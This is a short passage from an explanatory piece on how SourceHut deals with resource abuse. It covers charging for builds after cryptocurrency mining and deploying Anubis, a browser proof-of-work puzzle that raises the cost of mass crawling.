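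Site owners have responded by making their resources harder to overuse. SourceHut had earlier begun charging for its software-building service after people used it to mine cryptocurrency. In *You cannot have our user's data*, DeVault reported that parts of the site now use Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page. The puzzle takes very little computing for an ordinary reader, but the computing adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages.
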